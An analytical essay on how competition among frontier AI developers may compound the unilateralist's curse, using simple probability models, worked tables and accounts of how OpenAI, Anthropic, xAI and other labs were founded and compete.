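# Competition and the unilateralist's curse among AI developers

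## Two ways a dangerous step gets taken: misjudgment and rivalry

Frontier developers are the few organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Without the others' agreement, any of them can train a more powerful model, deploy it or release it for anyone to download, and the effects can reach people everywhere.

Two theories explain why a developer might take a dangerous step that does more harm than good. According to the theory of the unilateralist's curse, the developer misjudges the step. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful steps happen too often. According to the theory of races, developers accept extra risk to avoid falling behind, even when they judge that risk correctly. A race may also make the curse worse, but this does not follow from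 either theory as it stands.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an Oxford working paper, described the problem. A journal published the revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In a hypothetical example from the paper, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits exceed the costs, and the planet cools. In a historical example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have brought in wild rabbits, but it took only one to cause a disaster. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some in 1859, expecting that a few of them "could do little harm", and started a plague that ruined large areas of farmland.

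In their model, any of N agents can carry out the same initiative, a step whose effects fall on everyone. No agent knows the initiative's true value V*, its net worth to the common good. Each has only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, and in the main example they are as likely to be negative as positive. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if at least one agent goes ahead.

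Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent then goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, that is, if d is greater than −V*. Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is no larger than x. One agent holds back with probability F(−V*), all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

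Suppose the errors follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1) and V* = −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent acts wrongly if its error is above 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to 49.9% with four agents (the published paper gives this as just past 50%) and 57.8% with five, even though no agent has become worse at judging. The table compares these figures with the chance that the same group carries out an initiative as beneficial as this one is harmful (V* = 1).

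| Agents able to act | Harmful initiative goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good initiative goes ahead (V* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | over 99.9% |

More agents therefore help when the initiative is good. A lone agent would pass it up about one time in six, while a group of five almost never would. But a good initiative fails only if every agent errs on the side of caution, whereas one agent's error is enough to launch a bad one.

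Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that adding agents usually improves a group's average estimate, the effect known as the "wisdom of crowds", but also tends to push the highest estimate further above the true value. In the unilateralist's curse, the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken. The largest of five standard normal errors averages about 1.16, so if an initiative is worth −1, the most optimistic of five honest agents will typically value it slightly above zero.

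The size of the harm also matters, but only relative to the size of the errors. At V* = −2, with errors as before, at least one of five agents goes ahead 10.9% of the time. The curse is therefore a greater risk for actions whose harm is hard to tell from benefit than for plainly terrible ones.

### Asking for more before acting

An agent who understands this will set an action threshold, T, and go ahead only if its estimate of an initiative's value exceeds T, rather than whenever the estimate is positive. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for one case, in which the initiatives' values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the agents' errors have the same spread. In that case, a lone agent should use a threshold of zero, two agents should each use 0.54, and four should each use about 1.

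An agent should reason like a careful bidder at an auction. Its choice makes a difference only when nobody else acts, so it should estimate the initiative's value on that assumption. Suppose two agents both use a threshold of 0.54, and one of them has an estimate of exactly 0.54. On its own, this estimate implies an expected value of about 0.27, because on average half of any departure from zero is error. But the agent's decision matters only if the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, which is mild evidence against the initiative. Taking this into account lowers the expected value to about zero, the break-even point for going ahead.

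Raising the threshold for acting prevents many harmful initiatives while blocking few good ones. If four agents each act only when they estimate an initiative's value to be above 1, instead of above 0, the harmful initiative from the table goes ahead 8.8% of the time, down from 49.9%. The initiative that is as beneficial as that one is harmful still goes ahead about 94% of the time.

These exact thresholds depend on strong assumptions. The agents have to know how many others could act, how large everyone's errors tend to be, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that real agents would start from different beliefs, share some of their information and be unsure how many others there are, and they thought the full calculation would typically be infeasible for people. No developer could calculate its own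 threshold this way. Still, the more independent agents who could take the step, the better it should look before any one of them takes it. That direction depends less on these assumptions than the size of the correction does.

From this they drew a *principle of conformity*: where others could also act or block action alone, an agent acting for the common good should reduce its likelihood of doing so to a level expected to lift the curse. It can comply by pooling evidence with the others, discounting its own estimate, or leaving the decision to a vote, a law or some other shared procedure.

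Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history is awkward for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the people cleared to read them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue for the claim in its title. The original paper offers two possible explanations. Past societies may have deferred so much to authority that the curse pushed them back towards a sensible balance, and people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. The history in the first explanation seems to me less relevant than the general point behind it, that the curse does harm on balance only where nothing else holds people back.

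[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The general point behind this reply is that the curse does harm on balance only where nothing else holds people back."]

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions usually contain the damage. A chemist who sends a doubtful malaria drug on for testing does little harm, because many later tests can catch side effects. He expected the curse to matter most for small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, met all three conditions. Extreme harms are rare, so there is little data on them and estimates vary widely. In the model, if the spread of errors in the estimates doubles, an initiative twice as harmful goes ahead just as often.

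### A race with no mistakes in it

In an AI race, developers accept extra risk to avoid falling behind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, defines it similarly, as developers or states rapidly building and deploying AI for strategic or economic advantage, making the release of unsafe systems more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the idea. Several teams compete to finish first, and each can get ahead by taking less care over safety. A disaster is more likely if the winner has been less careful. The teams judge this risk correctly and choose what is best for themselves, given what the others do.

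In an invented example of how this can go wrong, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which goes to whoever launches first. If both take care, there is no danger and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one hurries, it is sure to launch first, but there is a 20% chance that its model causes a disaster, in which case the prize is lost and each developer loses 100. The hurrying developer expects 60 and the careful one −20. If both hurry, the risk of disaster is still 20% and each expects 20.

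A developer does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 60 rather than 50 if the rival doesn't hurry, and 20 rather than −20 if the rival does. So both hurry, even though both know the risk is 20%, and each ends up with 20 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had hurried.

If the risk rises to 50%, each developer expects −25 when both hurry. Yet a developer that takes care while its rival hurries expects −50, because the disaster would strike it anyway. At this level of risk, neither would hurry if it trusted the other to hold back. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found the same possibility in a formal model of competing firms. There is also some behavioural evidence from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*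 (2026), in which players' unsafe choices were more closely related to their position in the race than to the level of risk.

People inside the companies describe their position similarly. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. In their statement, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for games like the 20% example.

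The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky disputed the description, writing "They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The insiders' statement is good evidence that many of them feel pressure from rivals, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, since a company has reasons to blame its pace on others. It doesn't establish that the signatories judge the danger correctly, but it does make it hard to hold that risky steps come only from people who fail to see a risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI systems act as intended, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

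### What the curse leaves out

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Agents under the curse want the same thing but disagree about a fact, so pooling their evidence helps. The two developers in the invented example already agree about the facts, but each lacks assurance that the other will hold back. Developers in a race also care who wins, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assumed that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it.

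Misjudgment and rivalry can both contribute to the same decision. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues offered this as a possible case of the curse, and Rotblat did act alone on a judgment about the public good. But fear of a rival made him more willing to act, and his misjudgment was about that rival.

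Bostrom co-wrote the 2013 papers on the curse and on races, but neither refers to the other. The working paper on the curse limits the idea in two footnotes. In one, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the curse from bad choices made out of self-interest. Self-interested agents can make choices that are bad for the common good, either because their interests diverge from it or because they overestimate their own gain. The curse arises even among agents who all want what is best for everyone.

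The other footnote deals with optimism bias, a systematic tendency to estimate too favourably. This bias raises the danger, they wrote, and may lead even a single agent to take a very harmful step, but it is "unrelated to the curse". They are right, because an agent whose estimates run one unit too high will carry out an initiative worth −1 half the time, even if nobody else can act.

Anyone who claims that racing amplifies the unilateralist's curse must argue that rivalry strengthens the effect of having several developers judge separately when any one of them can act alone. It is not enough to show that competition makes developers more eager for a lead or more optimistic about safety, because either change would be dangerous even in a developer with no rivals able to take the same step.

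## What it means for competition to compound the curse

Competition compounds the curse if the two together raise the chance of a harmful step by more than the sum of what each would add alone. In that case, race pressure that would hardly matter if it affected only one developer could be dangerous if it affected ten.

The argument that this happens has six premises:

1. Competition increases the number of developers able to take a given step.
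2. It lowers their action thresholds, so they go ahead with steps that look less good than they would otherwise require.
3. It hurries them, so their estimates contain larger errors.
4. It rewards optimism, so their estimates lean towards "safe" or "worth it".
5. Each of these changes makes it more likely that some developer takes a harmful step.
6. Together they raise that likelihood by more than the sum of their separate effects.

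The first four claims are about how companies behave, so only evidence about companies can settle them. A small model is enough to test the last two, which are mathematical.

### Who has made the argument

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made nearly all of this argument. He argued that developers in a race trade safety work for speed, and that when one takes more risk, the others come under pressure to do the same. He also thought that having more developers was dangerous in itself, because their beliefs, values and incentives would vary. Even if most were careful, some would probably be overconfident about their systems, and others would tolerate more risk. In a footnote he compared this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

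Carlsmith doubted that such reasoning could settle much on its own. He noted that drug companies also compete to be first without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discussed three risks of competition between the United States and China: losing the race, setting off a war and losing control of AI. On the third, they argued that racing leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. They also argued that even responsible actors will disagree about what is safe, so development may be subject to the unilateralist's curse, "with the least cautious actor determining ...". They discussed both problems but did not claim that one multiplies the other.

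Other works use similar words for different ideas. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists race dynamics among its "risk amplifiers", meaning that competition worsens many kinds of AI risk, for instance by cutting safety evaluations short. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two rivals that can each deploy a powerful AI system first. A player who believes its own safety standards are better than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the possible disaster. Tan called this the unilateralist's curse, but this uses the term loosely, because the result doesn't depend on the most optimistic of several independent estimates. The model is better read as showing how a belief about a rival can lower the threshold for acting.

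### A formula for the combined effect

The formula below covers all four changes. It extends Bostrom and colleagues' model and does not come from their papers. The chance that one agent goes ahead is

p = 1 − Φ((T − V* − b) / s)

and the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here T is the action threshold and V* is the initiative's true value. The optimism bias, b, is how much estimates exceed V* on average, and s is the standard deviation of the random errors. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal error is no larger than x. An agent's typical estimate is V* + b, so the bracketed expression is how far that estimate falls below T, in units of s. With T and b at zero and s at 1, this is the original model with normal errors. For simplicity, all agents have the same T, b and s, and their errors are independent, although real developers share much of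 their evidence.

If an initiative is clearly bad, with V* = −2.5 and s = 1, a lone agent with a threshold of zero goes ahead by mistake 0.6% of the time, and at least one of ten such agents does so 6.0% of the time. If rivalry lowers the threshold to −0.5, an agent will go ahead even if it thinks the initiative is slightly harmful to the common good. A lone agent then goes ahead 2.3% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 20.6% of the time.

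If the two effects merely added up, the last figure would be 7.7%, which is the original 0.6% plus 5.4 percentage points for the extra agents and 1.7 for the lower threshold. The table shows the same calculation for less harmful initiatives.

| Agents and threshold | Clearly bad (V* = −2.5) | Mildly bad (V* = −1) | Slightly bad (V* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, T = 0 | 0.6% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
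| Ten agents, T = 0 | 6.0% | 82.2% | 97.5% |
| One agent, T = −0.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| Ten agents, T = −0.5 | 20.6% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Ten agents, T = −0.5, if the effects only added | 7.7% | 97.2% | over 100% |

The effects compound strongly for the clearly bad initiative and are almost exactly additive for the mildly bad one. They overlap for the slightly bad one, because at least one of the ten agents is nearly certain to make a mistake even if no one lowers their threshold.

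An agent's lower threshold changes the outcome only if none of the others was going to act anyway. For the clearly bad initiative, with thresholds at zero, the other nine all hold back 95% of the time. For the slightly bad one they all hold back less than 4% of the time. In general, a small reduction in everyone's threshold does more damage in a group than in a lone agent if

N × (1 − p)^(N−1) > 1

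For ten agents, this holds as long as each would err less than about 23% of the time. Competition therefore compounds the curse for steps that most developers would recognise as bad. For steps that seem about as likely to be good as bad, the curse alone causes nearly all the damage.

This limit applies where a single act does all the harm, as with the rabbits in Australia. If each further deployment adds to the danger, the number of developers who act also matters, and on average that number is N × p. For the slightly bad initiative, it rises from 3.1 to 5.0 of the ten agents when the threshold falls to −0.5, although the chance that somebody acts barely changes. The number of agents and the lower threshold always compound in this case, which fits Carlsmith's concern that small risks accumulate across many actors.

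Optimism and haste work through the same formula. An optimism bias of 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.5. For the clearly bad initiative, a 25% increase in the spread of errors also has that effect. If rivalry causes all three changes at once, a lone agent goes ahead 11.5% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 70.5% of the time. Adding up the separate effects of these changes and of the nine extra agents would give only 11.0%. The sizes of the changes are invented, but several modest pressures can evidently combine to make an unlikely mistake likely.

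The premise about haste holds only when the typical estimate is below the threshold, because only then do larger errors make action more likely. If the typical developer would already go ahead, larger errors lead some developers to hold back.

### A race that compounds without any mistakes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found a similar pattern between two incentives, using a model where nobody misjudges anything. In the model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all their stakes.

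Two forces push AI developers to go faster than they would under a common rule. Each developer counts only its own share of the risk its speed creates, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule is 6%. Counting only part of the risk on its own would raise that to 12%, and competing for the prize on its own would raise it to 33%. Together they raise it to 75%, an increase of 69 percentage points, which is about twice the 33-point sum of the separate increases.

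In Gan's model, as the number of developers grows from two to three to four, the share of computing power that each spends on capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. More rivals can therefore raise the danger in two ways, by adding people who might misjudge a step and by lowering everyone's threshold for taking it.

But this result assumes that the total risk at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each newcomer brings its own risk, competitive pressure peaks at three developers and then eases, so each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rose with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which went up to five developers.

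### A threshold that moves the wrong way

The best threshold for acting rises with the number of well-meaning agents, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate that it is about 1.5 for ten agents. If competition adds developers, it raises the threshold they should use. If it also lowers the threshold they do use, the gap between the two widens further.

For the clearly bad initiative, most of the danger comes from lowering the threshold below zero. With ten agents, it goes ahead 0.03% of the time at the best threshold of 1.5, 6.0% at zero and 20.6% at −0.5. For the mildly bad initiative, most of the danger comes from failing to raise the threshold above zero. It goes ahead 6.0% of the time at a threshold of 1.5, 82.2% at zero and 97.5% at −0.5. Evidence that a developer had kept its old standards as rivals arrived would therefore not show that those standards were high enough.

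### Why the act alone does not reveal the cause

The threshold T and the bias b appear in the formula only as the difference T − b. A developer that judges without bias but uses a threshold of −0.5 is therefore exactly as likely to go ahead as one that uses a threshold of zero but overestimates every step by 0.5. This holds whatever the step is worth, however large their random errors are, and however many others could act.

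An observer who sees only that a developer took a harmful step therefore cannot tell whether it was too optimistic or had lowered its threshold. Even a long record of its decisions, including the true value of every step, would not be enough to distinguish the two. Larger random errors would be visible in such a record, because they make a developer more likely both to take bad steps and to pass up good ones. With a threshold of zero, raising s from 1 to 1.25 cuts a lone developer's chance of taking a step worth +1 from 84% to 79%. Keeping s at 1 and lowering the threshold by 0.5, or adding an optimistic bias of the same size, raises that chance to 93%.

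Attributing a risky release to the "least cautious" developer leaves the cause unclear, because the phrase could describe either a company that sincerely believes its model is safe or one that sees the danger and accepts it for the sake of a lead. Only the sincere company is making the kind of mistake that the theory of the curse describes. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the developer believed before it acted, such as its internal risk estimates.

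### If the step is a good one

Everything that makes a harmful step more likely also makes a good one more likely. If most steps in AI development do more good than harm, having more developers with lower thresholds might be an improvement. The argument would then seem to depend on the sign of V*.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the general case for this view. Besides the whistleblower Ellsberg, its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who pressed his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It contrasts such people with the forces that discourage independent action, including conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters. These forces correspond to a high T in the formula. If thresholds are already much too high, anything that lowers them is welcome.

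But lowering thresholds can do net harm even if V* is usually positive. Ten unbiased agents with thresholds of zero will carry out an initiative of zero value 99.9% of the time, and a good one even more often. Lowering their thresholds to −0.5 therefore adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a good initiative's chance of going ahead, but 14.5 points to that of the clearly bad one. Even if 99 in 100 initiatives were good and one was that bad, the lower threshold would do more harm than good.

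Competition would help if something else, such as strict regulation or heavy legal liability, were keeping developers' thresholds too high. Conformity seems a less likely cause in this industry. Bostrom and colleagues observed that modern science honours those who are original and first, so little bias against acting alone may remain. Companies that sell AI also have commercial reasons to release.

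The model does not include time, so it omits a real benefit of competition, which is that people might get a useful system a year sooner. But timing can also count against competition, because a developer under pressure often has to choose between deploying now and deploying after more testing. Deploying now can be worse than waiting, even if the system will eventually do a great deal of good. Someone can therefore believe that AI is beneficial overall and still think that V* is negative for a particular release on a particular day.

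The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that past unilateralists may have been lucky. Many of them were in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well, so their successes may be closer to one winning bet than to many independent ones. A reader who replied to the essay thought the curse would be good "until it suddenly isn't", because some new technologies could do irreversible damage.

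The essay acknowledges that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for special caution. It argues that people in those fields widely understand the harms, so "unilateral action by altruists is at most a minor factor". This is reasonable for developers who are not under pressure, since a group of ten in the table carries out the clearly bad initiative only 6.0% of the time. But a lower threshold makes the greatest difference for clearly bad initiatives, more than tripling that figure.

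The objection is stronger against some of the remedies. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome. If ten independent regulators judged as accurately as the agents in the table and each had a veto, they would block an initiative worth +1 in 82.2% of cases.

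## Whether competition adds independent decision-makers

Most of the calculations above used ten agents with independent errors. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, and they may make the same mistakes because they learn from one another. The developers that competition adds strengthen the curse only if they can take a dangerous step and judge that step for themselves.

### Laboratories founded out of distrust

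Several frontier developers exist partly because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified ten years later that OpenAI essentially came out of a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI.

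The same distrust soon divided OpenAI. In 2017 its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, would use advanced AI to create a dictatorship. They objected for the same reason to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk left in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023, according to a timeline from OpenAI (2024). In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) attributed this to Musk's resentment of OpenAI's success, which he had predicted would never come. That is an opponent's account, and the trial did not test it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits.

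Anthropic's seven founders had also worked at OpenAI. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too heavily over safety. One of them, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that arguing was pointless when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

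The founders' public explanations call for some caution, because distrust of a rival is a more flattering motive than money or ambition. The emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence, because they were private and predate the lawsuit by years. They support the premise that competition adds developers, at least in OpenAI's case.

The evidence about national programmes is thinner. Rotblat's fear of a German bomb helped to start a British bomb programme, but in the OpenAI emails, fear of a foreign rival was changing an existing developer's plans and did not produce a new developer. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that it might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and a government project at some later, unspecified date. A national project that absorbed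 several laboratories would reduce the number of decision-makers.

### How many developers are near the frontier

One way to count developers is by how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, identified 33 models up to mid-2025 whose training probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Twelve developers built them, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built 19 of the 33.

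The number of such models is growing fast, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But one company can build many models, and a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier each year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

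Counting by computing capacity gives a smaller group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. At the end of 2025, their estimated capacity ranged from the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

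A count based on computing power misses developers who stay close to the leaders with much less of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier with roughly eleven times the training compute, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. A fair count for late 2026 is about five developers at the frontier and about five more within a year of it, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States.

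### What open weights add

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

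Moonshot's model was close to the frontier even before its weights were released. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on an independent index in October, compared with 53 for the leading OpenAI and Google models and 58 for the top model, from Anthropic. He noted that no open-weight model had previously come so close.

Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for skill at cyberattack and defence. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. All these figures may understate the lag behind the best existing models because, as Raschka pointed out, laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything.

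Within about a year, then, an ability that only a handful of companies had can become available to anyone who can rent the hardware. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. People who download such a model still cannot train a frontier model, but they can remove its safeguards or put it to a new use. One developer's decision to release weights therefore gives many other people decisions to make, though the theory of the curse applies only to those who are well-meaning.

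Competition probably encourages these releases, because giving a model away is one way for a company that is behind to win users.

### Why the frontier stays small

Competing costs far more than it did in 2017. In July of that year, Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, for about $12 million in equipment, and he thought human-level AI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in all. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

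Some developers have dropped out. Inflection, one of the twelve companies on the mid-2025 list, lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that xAI has merged with SpaceX. The merger did not reduce the number of frontier developers, but SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

Entry is also easier because developers can rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Estimates from Epoch AI imply that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a rich company could still join them.

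Whether a developer would want to compete depends on the prize and the cost of competing. Suppose the winner takes a prize worth 100, competing costs each entrant 20, and all entrants have an equal chance of winning. Then up to five can enter without expecting a loss. A prize of 200 would raise that limit to ten, but if rivalry also pushed the cost up to 40, the limit would fall back to five.

Latecomers rarely have an equal chance of winning. If the leaders are so far ahead that a newcomer has a 5% chance at the prize of 200, its expected winnings are 10, and it will stay out even if entering costs 20. In an ordinary market, it might still make money in sixth place. A winner-take-all prize therefore attracts entrants while the race looks open, but once someone seems likely to win, it deters all except perhaps those unusually hopeful about their chances.

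Musk's career illustrates both effects. In January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged with Tesla, and that December he told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He returned in 2023 with his own AI company, after ChatGPT had shown how much a newcomer could achieve.

### Mistakes in common

Ten developers make ten separate judgments only if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues assume this in their original model, but frontier developers have much in common. OpenAI recruited from Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Frontier developers all train similar kinds of neural network, partly on the same public text, and use many of the same tests. A popular test that misses a dangerous ability can mislead all of them at once. The gap between scores on public and private tests suggests how this might happen, because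 anyone who relied on public scores alone would overrate the open models.

The founders disagreed about who should lead, but they all decided that building advanced AI was better than staying out. People who think nobody should build it don't usually found AI companies. The developers' errors about whether to train a more powerful model are therefore likely to be closely correlated.

AI developers differ more about openness. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI came closer. A decade later, Moonshot publishes the weights of its best model, while Anthropic keeps its own private.

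A small change to the model shows how much shared errors matter. Let each developer's error be

d = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × e

where C is an error common to all the developers, e is the developer's own, and both follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation between any two developers' errors is ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The effective number of actors is the number of independent agents who would be equally likely to produce at least one mistaken act. The table gives the results for five developers with a threshold of zero and a mildly bad initiative (V* = −1).

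| Correlation of errors (ρ) | At least one of five goes ahead | Effective number of actors | All five go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 5.0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 3.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 2.1 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.0 | 15.9% |

Shared errors make it less likely that at least one of the five developers goes ahead, but far more likely that all five do. If all five are wrong together, none of them objects, and their agreement can look like confirmation. The average number of developers that go ahead is 0.79 out of five, whatever the correlation between their errors. So if every deployment adds to the harm, shared errors don't reduce the expected damage.

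The effective number of independent developers also depends on the initiative. For the clearly bad initiative (V* = −2.5), five developers with a correlation of 0.5 amount to 4.2 independent ones, up from 3.1, because very large errors seldom coincide. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse least for clearly bad initiatives, where a lower threshold worsens it most. This assumes that errors are normally distributed. If a shared test failed completely, every developer could make a very large error at once.

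### How many actors to assume

About five developers can train a frontier model, and their judgments about whether to do it are probably correlated at between 0.5 and 0.8, so the formula should use an N of two or three.

About ten developers could release the weights of a model near the frontier, and their views on openness differ more. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce ten developers to 4.5 effective actors for a mildly bad release, so four or five is a reasonable figure. The figure should be higher for an older or weaker model, since more developers have one to release.

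Far more people can publish a method, such as a cheaper way to train models or a way around their safeguards. They include university groups and individual researchers who leave a company. A hundred groups with a correlation of 0.5 would amount to about eleven independent actors, so an N of around ten is plausible here.

These numbers are rough because the correlations are guesses, but the earlier examples with ten independent agents seem to fit publishing better than training. With three agents, lowering the threshold from zero to −0.5 raises the clearly bad initiative's chance of going ahead from 1.9% to 6.7%, compared with a rise from 6.0% to 20.6% with ten. The effects of having more agents and a lower threshold still compound with three agents, since adding the two effects together would give only 3.5%.

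## Why a rival lowers the bar for action

A developer with no rivals can compare launching a model now with launching a safer one later. If a rival might launch first, waiting becomes less attractive, and the developer may take a step it would otherwise have rejected. The formula for the combined effect represents this as a lower action threshold, T. Game theorists have modelled several ways this could happen, and they disagree about whether a rational developer would race at all.

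### Trading safety for speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

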